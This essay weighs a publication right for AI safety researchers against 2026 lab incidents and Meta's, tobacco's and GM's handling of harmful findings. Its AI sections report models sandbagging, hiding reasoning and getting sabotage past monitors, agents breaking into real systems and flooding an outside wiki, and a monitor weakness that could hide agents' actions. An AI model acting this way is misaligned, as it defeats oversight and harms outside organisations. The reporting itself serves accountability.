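Safety researchers can leave a lab that neglects their work. Jan Leike, who co-led the OpenAI team responsible for keeping very advanced AI under human control, resigned in 2024, saying the team hadn't received the computing power it was promised. He then joined Anthropic, according to The Hindu's *ChapGPT-maker OpenAI partners with AI Safety Institute*. David Robinson, a senior member of OpenAI's Safety Systems team, quit in September 2026 and published a scathing article about the company's "unimpeded optimism" (Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026)).

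Neither man is reported to have left because the company buried his findings. Leike wanted more resources, and Robinson objected to the company's general attitude. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought all the leading labs were racing too fast. Labs today recruit safety researchers without offering a publication right, so the threat to leave over publication alone is probably weak.

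A researcher's freedom to resign and explain why might matter more when a lab cancels a study than when it withholds one, because a researcher whose proposal was rejected has no finding to publish. Sam Altman said in 2024 that OpenAI would remove the indefinite non-disparagement clause that had discouraged former staff from speaking out. A lab could still protect itself by hiring people who seem unlikely to cause trouble, which would keep its safety team fully staffed but change the questions the team asks.

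### Being believed about good results

Suppose a lab announces that its model passed a test for sabotage. Readers can't tell whether this was the only test or the best result out of ten. If the lab's researchers were free to publish any other results, their silence would be some evidence that there was nothing bad to report. A publication right could therefore make the lab's good results more credible, and so more useful to the lab.

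Labs do seem to value being believed. In November 2026 METR published a report, based on internal data and interviews with staff, which concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company's heavy redactions left outsiders less able to verify the report. He said the missing details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. Those may be good reasons, but readers still have to trust Anthropic about what it removed.

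OpenAI has accepted some limits on its power to edit outside assessors' reports. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors it took on in November 2026, says OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to TheZvi. OpenAI presumably agreed because few people would believe a report that it could censor at will.

The earlier calculation for a single study left out this benefit. That study had a 0.7 chance of finding no hazard, and the lab's expected gain under the publication right was −2.2. If the right made each clean result worth 3.2 more to the lab because people would believe it, the expected gain would be just above zero and the lab would run the study.

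Nobody knows whether credibility is worth that much. Labs can also gain some of it while giving up less, by letting outsiders they choose examine questions they choose. And a right to publish would reassure readers only if they thought researchers felt free to use it. About three weeks before OpenAI fired him, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and "very happy" to be allowed to say so. OpenAI says it fired him for other reasons, but an outsider who doubts that would have less reason to take his former colleagues' silence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

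### What labs did after bad news in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published findings that made them look bad, and both then faced official inquiries. If such exposure quickly discourages research, their testing should have decreased afterward.

OpenAI reported bad news in *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September. Misbehavior was harder for people to detect by reading GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, than by reading Sol's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them.

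OpenAI published this alongside more flattering results. For example, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for serious misbehavior. Fortune (2026) noted that The Information had reported on Astra's hidden reasoning earlier that week, so OpenAI had also partly lost the option of staying silent.

Anthropic had more freedom to say nothing. On 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions. OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in at Hugging Face had prompted Anthropic to look for such cases.

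Testing shrank at first. Anthropic paused external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly paused internal ones, then restarted both with stronger safeguards. In August, OpenAI said that a significant number of jobs involving Astra remained paused until they met a stricter security standard, and that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new systems first. The tests had resulted in break-ins to other people's computers, which is enough to explain the pauses without assuming that the labs feared publication.

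Anthropic's investigation grew after its July disclosure, which was based on a search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did. While gathering transcripts for METR to review, staff found a set that the search had missed, and it contained a fourth incident. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Anthropic also retracted its earlier statement that Claude appeared to believe the targets were simulated. It now thinks Claude's reasoning was biased toward that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it. In a replica of the worst incident, the model responsible took severely harmful actions roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. Anthropic published those figures and added tests for the behavior to its pre-release checks.

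OpenAI carried out a broad review of its agents' activity and notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity linked to its systems (KBC's *OpenAI fires workers for mishandling ‘sensitive information’*). It also let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal monitoring system between 21 July and 11 August. The evaluators found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards.

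Most of the official response came later. California opened its investigation in September and sued on 16 November. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, began a probe over the summer but didn't send Anthropic and OpenAI formal demands for documents on safety incidents until October (CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Most of the growth in testing therefore happened before the labs knew how serious the consequences of their disclosures would be. If a lab's lawyers began advising against certain studies in October, the effect could take a year or more to show.

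The bigger problem with this evidence is that both labs still had discretion over what to disclose, and they used it. OpenAI admitted in September that it hadn't disclosed an episode in which its agents wrote to outside websites. Independent researchers had just revealed the episode after finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)). Reuters noted that labs have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after outsiders found them (Hindustan Times' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*). On 16 September OpenAI published a framework promising to lean toward transparency, but the company still sets that policy itself. A lab may be willing to search hundreds of millions of transcripts because it knows it can decide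 later what to say about them.

The growth was also concentrated in work on agents that escape their limits, which worry customers and regulators and are hard for a lab to ignore. There is less evidence about slower harms to users. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT coached people, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. The following month Anthropic published a paper on better safety tests, which notes that a model can score well by refusing every question about suicide without making anyone safer (Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Anthropic is evidently still working on the subject, but publishing advice on how to test for a harm is less risky for the company than publishing how often Claude causes it.

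Some of the legal pressure on labs concerns the tests themselves. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in hacks, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. A lab might run fewer dangerous tests for that reason alone, regardless of what its researchers could publish. OpenAI says that California has singled it out over a problem that every major lab has identified (The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). If that is true, a lab's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to let another company report a problem first.

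Overall, the events of 2026 are evidence against the idea that labs stop investigating as soon as a finding gets them into trouble. They don't show what labs would do if they couldn't decide which findings to release.

### A hundred studies at once

The calculation for a single study extends to a whole research program. The cost of a study (1), the chance that it finds a hazard (0.3), the loss from publicity (L = 40) and the chance of exposure (r = 0.1 under discretion, 0.6 under the publication right) stay the same. Suppose the lab has 100 possible studies, and B, the value to the lab of knowing about the hazard, is spread evenly across them from 0 to 40. All these numbers are invented.

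The lab runs a study if 0.3B − 1 − 0.3rL is above zero, so B must exceed about 3.3 + rL. When the lab has discretion over publication, that threshold is about 7.3, and the lab runs 82 of the 100 studies. It finds 24.5 hazards on average, of which 2.5 become public. With a guaranteed right to publish, the threshold rises to about 27.3, and the lab runs only 32 studies. It then finds 9.5 hazards on average, of which 5.7 become public. Because the right cuts the number of hazards the lab finds by more than half but more than doubles the number that become public, one side could be correct about what the lab knows and the other about what the public knows.

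The count of public hazards makes the right look somewhat better than it is, because it ignores which hazards become public. Under the right, all 5.7 come from studies with B above 27, where the lab badly wanted the answer and had good reason to fix the problem. The lab would not run the 50 studies with B between 7 and 27. Under discretion, those studies would have found 15 hazards, of which 1.5 would have leaked. If they include most of the research on harms to people outside the lab, the public would learn less about such harms under the right, even though it would learn more overall.

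The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time. In each cell, the first number is for discretion and the second is for the publication right.

| Case | Studies run | Hazards found | Hazards made public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original numbers | 82 → 32 | 24.5 → 9.5 | 2.5 → 5.7 |
| Publicity costs half as much (L = 20) | 87 → 62 | 26 → 18.5 | 2.6 → 11.1 |
| Publicity costs twice as much (L = 80) | 72 → 0 | 21.5 → 0 | 2.2 → 0 |
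| Leaks and lawsuits already expose 30% of findings | 62 → 32 | 18.5 → 9.5 | 5.6 → 5.7 |
| The lab needs the findings more (B from 20 to 40) | 100 → 63 | 30 → 19 | 3 → 11.4 |
| The lab needs the findings less (B from 0 to 20) | 63 → 0 | 19 → 0 | 1.9 → 0 |
| The lab can move any study for an extra cost of 1 | 82 → 73 | 24.5 → 22 | 2.5 → 2.2 |

The result depends mostly on how L compares with B. With the other numbers unchanged, the public learns more with guaranteed publication rights if L is below about 52, and less if it is above. The zeros appear only because the model assumes that every hazard is equally embarrassing and that every manager calculates perfectly. A real lab would run some of those studies out of curiosity or conscience, or because a law required them. The model also ignores that a researcher can stay silent once the lab has fixed the problem, which would lower r for the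 hazards that the lab deals with properly.

### Where the two sides disagree

People disagree about how much exposure the right would add to what leaks and lawsuits already create. Even at a lab that already leaks heavily, the right could discourage research. In the fourth row of the table, raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the hazards the lab finds by about half, and the public learns of almost no more hazards than before. In this model, the number of public hazards peaks when r is about 0.46 and then falls, because the lab drops studies faster than the share made public grows. A right that adds a moderate amount of exposure could therefore inform the public better than a stronger one.

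People also disagree about how badly labs need the findings. The training rollback at Anthropic and the cancelled release at OpenAI suggest that B is large for flaws that make a model unreliable. There is little comparable evidence that labs spend heavily to investigate slow harms to users or society, and the reports about OpenAI's economic research suggest the opposite. The objection will therefore tend to seem weaker to people who think mostly about rogue agents than to people who think mostly about lonely teenagers.

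The effect of the right also depends on how easily a lab can avoid it. In the last row of the table, the lab can give any study to a contractor who can't publish, for an extra cost of 1, which keeps r at 0.1. The lab then moves every study it runs to the contractor. It finds nearly as many hazards as before, and the public hears of slightly fewer than under discretion. That would be a poor outcome for supporters of the right, but it would also mean that critics were wrong to expect much less research.

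The last disagreement is partly about values, because it depends on whether it is better for the lab or the public to know about a hazard. With the original numbers, the publication right leads the lab to make 15 fewer findings and the public to learn of about 3 more. To make up for the loss, public knowledge of a hazard would have to add about 4.6 times as much value as the lab's private knowledge of it. That seems unlikely for a flaw that only the lab can fix and already wants to fix. It is more plausible for a hazard that the lab would have left alone, or one that parents, doctors or rival labs could act on if they knew about it.

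## What Meta did after its research was exposed

Lawsuits against Meta have produced an unusually full record of how a technology company decided whether to keep studying the harm its products might do. Meta's trouble with its own research began in 2014, when the company was still called Facebook, with an experiment it had chosen to publish.

*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes an experiment that altered the news feeds of nearly 700,000 Facebook users for a week in 2012. Users who saw fewer cheerful posts went on to write slightly gloomier ones, and users who saw fewer gloomy posts wrote slightly more cheerful ones. The effect was tiny, but Facebook hadn't asked the users for permission, and the paper caused an outcry.

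The bioethicist Michelle Meyer and colleagues warned in a Nature commentary, *Misjudgements will drive social trials underground* (2014), that the outrage could discourage useful research and lead companies to hide it. Facebook continued to publish some studies, including one of the 2020 US election that Clegg (2023) presented as a landmark in openness in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*. But it did not publish much of its research on harm. When US senators asked about its research on Instagram and young people, Facebook replied that this was "kept confidential to promote frank and open dialogue and brainstorming internally", according to Fortune's *What Facebook is hiding from us* (2021).

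This looks like what Meyer and colleagues predicted. But companies rarely publish studies of their own customers, so Facebook might have kept these private even if there had been no outcry. A company also needs control over what its researchers publish to keep doing research in secret. Under a publication right, it would have to put up with the research, stop doing it, or move it elsewhere.

### The emails of September 2021

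On 14 September 2021, the Wall Street Journal reported on documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. In the company's own research, 32% of teenage girls reported that Instagram added to their unhappiness at times when they already disliked their bodies.

The next day Mark Zuckerberg emailed his senior executives that recent events had made him consider "whether we should change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". He headed the email "privileged and confidential", but New Mexico's attorney general obtained it through discovery. It became public in February 2026, when The Verge's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* described the exchange. Hughes and Swift (2026), in *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show*, put his question more starkly, as whether the company should stop researching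 mental health harms to its users.

Zuckerberg argued that companies which studied less had an easier time. Apple didn't "seem to study any of this stuff", he wrote, and this had "worked surprisingly well for them". Meta reported more child sexual abuse material than its rivals, which made it look as if more abuse took place on its platforms. He thought YouTube was deliberately avoiding research into its problems, while Twitter and Snap might lack the money for it. Platformer's *Why these Facebook research scandals are different* describes some of his employees making a similar complaint, asking why nobody was demanding internal research from YouTube, Twitter or TikTok.

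Zuckerberg's description of his competitors was partly unfair, since The Verge notes that YouTube and Snap have both made some of their safety work public. But a chief executive who believes his rivals have benefited from ignorance may act on that belief even if it is wrong. The hospital studies described earlier show that an institution can look worse because it searches harder for problems. In his email, Zuckerberg treated that effect as a reason to reconsider Meta's research.

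At least two executives argued for continuing the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice president, expected more leaks unless the company found "a way to eradicate them". Even so, he said the research was "the responsible thing to do". David Ginsberg, another vice president, largely agreed and added that the research helped Meta make a good product, apart from any benefit to society.

Olivan's reply comes closest in the exchange to a judgment about a publication right, because he assumed that Meta couldn't keep its findings secret and still wanted the research. He also suggested narrowing the research to areas where there was a clear correlation between using Meta's products and the problem. That would mean studying less, and a company often needs research to find out whether there is a correlation at all. A rule like Olivan's would protect work on harms Meta already knew about but could prevent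 initial research on others.

A few days later Guy Rosen, an executive responsible for the integrity of Meta's platforms, drew up a range of options with the advantages and drawbacks of each. The mildest was to centralize the teams working on highly sensitive topics so that Meta could control who saw their material. The most extreme was to disband those teams and outsource the work as needed. He called the list a preliminary exercise, so it doesn't show that anybody at Meta favored the extreme option.

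The executives recommended centralising. They planned to announce the change shortly after Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified to Congress, but Mosseri objected that the news would leak and make it look as if he had been hiding something. Meta announced it before he testified.

Zuckerberg publicly defended the research. After Haugen testified to Congress, he asked why Meta would "create an industry-leading research program" if it wanted to ignore research (Zuckerberg, in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*). He also warned that attacking companies for studying their effects on the world would teach them that it was safer not to look. According to the encyclopedia article *2021 Facebook leak*, Facebook had by then published some of the leaked research itself, while complaining that reporters had mischaracterised it. Publishing it can't have done the company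 much further harm, since newspapers already had it.

### Why Meta's solution wouldn't work against a publication right

Centralising is a sensible response to leaks, because the risk of a leak depends largely on how many people can open a document. Suppose each person with access to a study has a 1 in 2,000 chance of leaking it. If 2,000 employees can read it, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. If Meta restricts access to 50 people, the chance falls to about 2.5%.

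Suppose five researchers carried out the study, and each has the right to publish it and a 20% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them publishes is about 67%, even if nobody else in the company ever sees the study. The company could lower that chance by assigning fewer researchers, or more compliant ones, or by not running the study. These numbers are invented, and colleagues' decisions to publish wouldn't be independent, but restricting access to the study does little to prevent publication when the researchers are free to publish it themselves.

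Meta's decision to keep its researchers in 2021 is therefore less reassuring than it first appears. It kept them partly because it had an easy way to make another leak less likely. If the researchers had had a right to publish, that measure would have achieved little, and outsourcing the work to contractors without that right would have looked more attractive.

A publication right might also have provoked less resentment than the leak. Haugen released internal documents that weren't written for outsiders, and Meta has complained about the consequences ever since. In August 2026 one of its senior data analysts told a Tennessee jury that Meta shouldn't release its user research, because the leak had shown him how such work could be "misinterpreted and misrepresented" (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). A researcher who publishes a study can explain the sample,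 the method and the limits of the result. A hostile reader could still quote the worst line, but the explanation would answer part of Meta's complaint.

### What researchers say happened next

After the leak, Meta imposed new rules on research into "sensitive" topics, including children, gender, race and harassment. *Former Meta researchers*, a news report based on internal documents obtained by the Washington Post, says the rules advised researchers to "be mindful" about how they framed studies and to avoid terms such as "illegal".

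The most serious allegations came in 2025 from current and former staff who had worked on virtual reality. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to the Senate that September. In his written answers, Sattizahn (2025) says that Meta's lawyers delayed studies until researchers changed them to collect less incriminating data. He says they also barred analyses that might make Meta's products look harmful, and controlled how researchers worded their reports and which colleagues could read them. By his account, lawyers reviewed and edited nearly every report he published at Meta after Haugen's disclosures, and threatened researchers who objected.

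Others described the same pressure being applied earlier, before evidence of harm was collected. Whistleblower Aid's *Multiple company whistleblowers expose Meta for repeatedly covering up dangers to kids* says one researcher felt uneasy about instructions to avoid work that would generate evidence of harm to children, and that a manager told the researcher to "swallow that ick". At the U.S. Senate hearing, a senator relayed the claim that Meta had told researchers not to ask teenagers questions that might lead them to talk about harm. According to techyes' *Meta whistleblowers hearing virtual reality*, Sattizahn called the system "legal surveillance", and he and Savage testified that Meta had learned from the leak to stop creating such documents.

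If these accounts are accurate, Meta studied less and recorded less within studies that it still carried out. A survey of children in virtual reality that leaves out the question about harassment costs nearly as much as the full version, and the company can still cite it as a safety study.

Meta denies that its lawyers did anything improper. It said they had long worked with its research teams, and that there was nothing controversial about explaining legal privilege to researchers or telling them when work might need legal advice. Savage (2025) quotes this reply in her written answers and responds that the lawyers went well beyond advice, preventing some work and editing other work afterwards to obscure the findings. Meta also said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022.

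That figure is evidence that the research continued. It doesn't conflict with the researchers' account, since they were complaining about what lawyers had removed from the studies. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to compare the researchers' original proposals with the versions Meta approved. The whistleblowers had first-hand knowledge and gave documents to Congress, but they were accusing their former employer, and each saw only part of the company.

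### What the judges said about the lawyers' advice

Better evidence comes from the District of Columbia's lawsuit against Meta over teenagers' mental health. Meta had handed over four documents in discovery and then demanded them back, claiming legal privilege. Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia read them and ruled against Meta in October 2025. The *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes messages between Meta researchers, from November 2022 to July 2023, about advice they had received from the company's lawyers.

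In two of the documents, the lawyers advised removing parts of the research that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. Another was about the lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of the risk in lawsuits. The last was about a presentation researchers had planned to give executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. Williams noted that Meta didn't dispute the accuracy of these messages.

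Legal privilege doesn't cover advice that a client seeks in order to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had used its lawyers to obscure its liability, which was enough to remove the privilege. Probable cause is a low standard, and she said that whether Meta had acted on the advice was not a question before her. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed" (Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*). Even if that is true, it doesn't address the blocking or redesigning of research, because a blocked study has no findings to delete.

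Other courts have been less willing to call this misconduct. In January 2026 a federal judge in California declined to apply the same crime-fraud exception to certain Meta documents about research on young users (Field (2026), *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*). These may be the same four documents, since the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* cites a California order from that week about "Four Meta Documents". Williams refused to reconsider her ruling and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it now described the messages (Curley (2026), *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). In July 2026 the District's appeals court declined to overturn her ruling, but it held only that she had made no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that had supported Meta.

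The judges disagree about whether Meta can keep the advice secret, but there is much less doubt that its lawyers tried to shape research on teenagers. All four documents date from after October 2022, when Meta already faced a large group of related lawsuits, and the reasons the researchers recorded were investigations and litigation, not press coverage. An AI lab that granted a publication right but faced no lawsuits might have less reason to send lawyers into its research meetings, though OpenAI and Anthropic now both face lawsuits.

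### Research that Meta dropped before the leak

Some of the best-known evidence against Meta concerns a study that ended before Haugen's leak. In a project called Mercury, researchers asked people to stop using Facebook for a week. The newsletter selfctrl, which dates the project to 2019, reports that participants became less depressed, anxious and lonely, and that Meta's own researchers described the effect as causal. Plaintiffs suing Meta say the company then called off further work and didn't publish the result. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, told Reuters in 2025 that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

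Meta's explanation has some merit. People in such a study know they have given up Facebook, and those who expect to feel better without it may report that they do. But a company that wanted the answer could have designed a better study, and the plaintiffs say Meta did not pursue the question further.

Meta could also release part of a result. Lawyers suing the company claim it published an estimate that at most 3.1% of American Facebook users experienced "problematic use" but withheld less flattering information. One of the lawyers called the published figure "a lie" (The Markup's *We're basically pushers* (2026)). Responding to the lawsuits in general, Meta said they oversimplify the causes of young people's mental health problems.

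With a publication right, the researchers in both cases could have published their full results. But if Meta had known that, it might not have run the Mercury study at all. The company presumably hoped for a reassuring answer, like the sellers in the economic models described earlier, and without a publication right it could keep a bad one to itself.

The timing also makes it harder to blame the leak for everything that came later. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that documents unredacted in October 2026 show Meta rebuffing internal efforts to study how social media affects teenagers' health. Unless such refusals became more common after September 2021, they show how Meta behaved when it had discretion and provide little evidence of how exposure affected it.

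### The verdicts and the settlement

In March 2026, two juries found against Meta in the same week. A New Mexico jury found that the company had failed to protect minors from sexual predators and had misled the public about safety, and ordered it to pay $375 million. A Los Angeles jury agreed with a 20-year-old woman that Instagram and YouTube had addictive designs aimed at young people. It awarded her $3 million (Harvard Gazette, 2026), and punitive damages later brought the total to $6 million. Meta said it would appeal both verdicts and that teenagers' mental health "cannot be linked to a single app" (NPR, *What's next for Meta in the wake of trial losses and layoffs?*, 2026).

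In August, a judge in the New Mexico case ruled that Meta had contributed to a public nuisance and ordered it to pay another $567 million, for a total of $942 million (Gil (2026), in *Meta Officially Ruled a 'Public Nuisance'*). Later that month, Meta settled with 47 states for up to $17 billion over ten years while denying their allegations, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The states began investigating after the Wall Street Journal's 2021 reports (Los Angeles Times (2026), in *Meta to pay $17 billion, overhaul Facebook and Instagram*), so the leak probably contributed to the settlement. But they also accused Meta of collecting data on children under 13, which is separate from its research on mental health.

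The settlement is huge by most standards but affordable for Meta, which had revenue of $201 billion in 2025. Ten equal payments would each be less than 1% of that. A company could reasonably see the settlement as a tolerable price for research that helped it build its products, or as a reason to stop collecting evidence.

Jurors in both trials saw a lot of Meta's research. JawaPos' *Kekalahan Hukum Meta Ancam Masa Depan Riset AI* (2026), an Indonesian report, mentions internal surveys of how many teenagers received unwanted sexual messages on Instagram, and the halted study of people who used Facebook less. Meta's lawyers called some of this research outdated, misleading and taken out of context. Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive who testified in both trials, said the findings seemed to contradict how Meta portrayed itself in public.

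Boland's point suggests that Meta was hurt partly by the gap between what it knew and what it told people. New Mexico's complaint alleged that disclosing the harms would have corrected the company's misleading claims of safety. If researchers had published the surveys at the time, Meta would have found it hard to keep making those claims, and the state would have had a weaker case that Meta deceived anyone. Meta could also have avoided the contradiction by never running the surveys. A company is therefore most exposed to an accusation of deception when it does the research and keeps it secret. Publication offers much less protection against a claim that the product was defective, because the injured person can quote the published study.

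Knowing less about their own risks may not have protected Meta's competitors much either. In 2021 Zuckerberg described YouTube as hiding from scrutiny, yet the Los Angeles jury found it liable alongside Meta. The verdict shows that a company can stay "below the radar", as Zuckerberg put it, and still end up in court, but one verdict can't show how much worse YouTube would have fared if it had held more damaging studies.

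### What this suggests about AI labs

Soon after the March verdicts, CNBC's *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reported that AI companies would have to consider whether to keep funding research on their products' effects or suppress it. Vanian noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had invested heavily in researchers who study how AI affects users and publish their findings. Eberly's *Meta's Court Losses Put AI Governance Under New Pressure* summarises another concern from the CNBC report, that companies may focus on technical questions about their models and neglect the effects on people, especially children.

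These are predictions, and neither article identifies an AI lab that cancelled a study because of the verdicts. But the concern fits the earlier argument about which research is most vulnerable, because a study of whether a chatbot makes teenagers lonelier would closely resemble the research that got Meta into trouble.

AI labs may also face more legal risk than Meta did. For years Meta relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects internet platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI* (Olson, 2026) reports that legal experts think the law doesn't cover AI models, which generate their own content. The $42 billion combines the August settlement with a $25 billion penalty over Facebook's privacy practices, which Meta is appealing and lawyers expect a court to reduce. Olson expects internal warnings and test results to shape future judgments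 against AI companies as well.

Meta's history gives considerable support to critics of a publication right. Within a day of the exposure, its chief executive was considering cutting back research, and the company later tightened its control over sensitive work. Supporters can reply that Meta kept studying these subjects through four years of hostile press coverage and litigation, when it could have disbanded the teams. But Meta's researchers had no guaranteed right to publish during this period, so nobody there had to decide whether to approve a study knowing that the researchers could publish the results.

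No one outside Meta has been able to compare how many studies of harm its researchers proposed, and how many it approved, before and after September 2021. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether Meta kept investigating harm or kept its research department but gave it safer questions. The emails are good evidence of what executives thought, and the whistleblowers' accounts are fair evidence of what some researchers experienced, but neither shows how often researchers proposed such studies or how often Meta approved them.

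The settlement with the states could provide a closer test. According to NPR, it requires Meta to bring in an outside auditor, who will have wide access to the company's information and may talk to the attorneys general. That falls short of a right to publish, but Meta will have less control over where the auditor's findings go. If Meta's research on teenagers shrinks once the auditor arrives, critics of publication rights will have stronger evidence than they had from the leak. They would still have to rule out ordinary cost-cutting, since Meta laid off about 700 people in the spring of 2026, many of them in the virtual-reality division where Sattizahn and Savage had worked.

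## How litigation taught companies to write less down

Meta's lawyers worried about research on teenagers because the people suing the company could demand to see it. Companies in other industries faced this problem decades earlier. Some kept collecting information but changed what they wrote about it, who commissioned it, or how long they kept it. The lawsuits involving these companies offer the best evidence about recording less, although none of the companies is known to have given its researchers the right to publish.

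### Why a memo can be expensive

In a negligence case, a memo written before the injury can settle whether the company knew of the danger. Punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant, usually require something worse than carelessness, such as ignoring a known danger. The memo can help prove that too, and its date shows how long the company waited to act.

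Meta's trials in March 2026 show how this works. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Cases Rewrite Playbook, Sidestep Free Speech Shield* (2026), a commentary for company lawyers, mentions an internal report from July 2020 that listed weaknesses in how Instagram protected children, such as how hard it was to report disappearing videos. Other documents revealed that an account could be reported 16 times for predatory behavior before it faced a ban. The commentary warns that every internal debate over such features is now potential evidence. It still recommends that companies identify risks at the start of the design process, with lawyers involved from the beginning.

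The amount a memo could cost an AI company is harder to estimate, because courts have decided so little about AI companies' liability. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida allowed claims of defective design and failure to warn to go ahead, but the parties settled before the court ruled on them, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Mondaq adds that no court has yet adopted a general theory of what AI companies owe the people their products harm.

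### Tobacco research under the lawyers

In July 1995 the medical journal JAMA published a series of papers based on internal documents from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson and its parent, British American Tobacco. The opening paper, *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995), presents the series as an account of how the industry tried to avoid product liability lawsuits and manipulated research on smoking. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) examines lawyers' role in choosing which scientific projects the industry funded.

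Lawyers gave the companies a way to keep research confidential. If the head of research orders a study, the report is an ordinary business record, and the other side in a lawsuit can demand it. If a lawyer orders the same study to prepare for litigation, the company can argue that the report is part of its legal advice. Taylor's *Tobacco Lawyers and the Case For Cover-up Reform* describes a Committee of Counsel made up of the tobacco companies' top in-house lawyers. From 1964, the committee took control of finding supposedly independent scientists to do research and testify. A federal judge later concluded that this was an attempt to abuse legal privilege.

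The lawyers also worried about what employees appeared to believe. In 1970 David Hardy, an outside lawyer, wrote to Brown & Williamson's general counsel about the litigation risk from comments suggesting that staff thought smoking was an established health hazard. Hardy was objecting to the conclusions people drew, so the company could have followed his advice and still kept every measurement it had made.

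Minnesota Daily's *Documents indicate tobacco lawyers, researchers consulted* covers a trial in which the state of Minnesota confronted the tobacco industry with its own documents. One passage proposed having scientists rewrite sections of their work "which appear objectionable". Scott Appleton, a Brown & Williamson scientist, testified that he saw nothing inappropriate in lawyers advising on reports, especially ambiguous ones, and a defence lawyer complained that the documents were being taken out of context. Appleton has a point, since a lawyer can legitimately ask a scientist to fix a sentence that overstates a result. But industry lawyers also told company scientists not to publish results that could do damage. A publication right would have overridden that instruction, but the lawyers could still have chosen which projects got money.

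Much of the secrecy eventually failed. The JAMA papers relied on documents from an anonymous source, from Congress and from the private papers of a former British American Tobacco officer. The European Environment Agency says that lawsuits later led to the release of millions more, and that outsiders have no such view into most other industries. The known cases are a biased sample, because a company that hid its records successfully would not appear in it. Even in the tobacco case, 31 years passed between the founding of the Committee of Counsel and the JAMA papers.

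Tobacco is also a more extreme case than AI. Cigarette companies spent decades denying the central danger of their only important product, while AI labs have published many of their own models' failures. The tobacco industry's history shows how far legal control of research can go, but it is weak evidence of what a typical company would do.

### General Motors' list of words

In May 2014 General Motors (GM) admitted that it had failed to report a dangerous ignition switch on time and agreed to pay $35 million, the most the law then allowed for a related series of violations. The switch could slip out of the "run" position, which cut the car's power and sometimes kept the airbags from inflating. GM recalled about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. The switches were linked to 124 deaths and 275 injuries, according to Automotive Fleet's *GM Resolves NHTSA Oversight* (2017).

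NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), the US road safety regulator's settlement with GM, includes slides from a January 2008 GM training session for engineers who designed interior trim. One slide lists nearly 70 "judgment words" to keep out of reports and presentations. The list includes lurid terms such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but also ordinary words such as "dangerous", "defect", "failure", "problem" and "safety". Another slide suggests saying that a defective part "does not perform to design" and that a safety matter "has potential safety implications".

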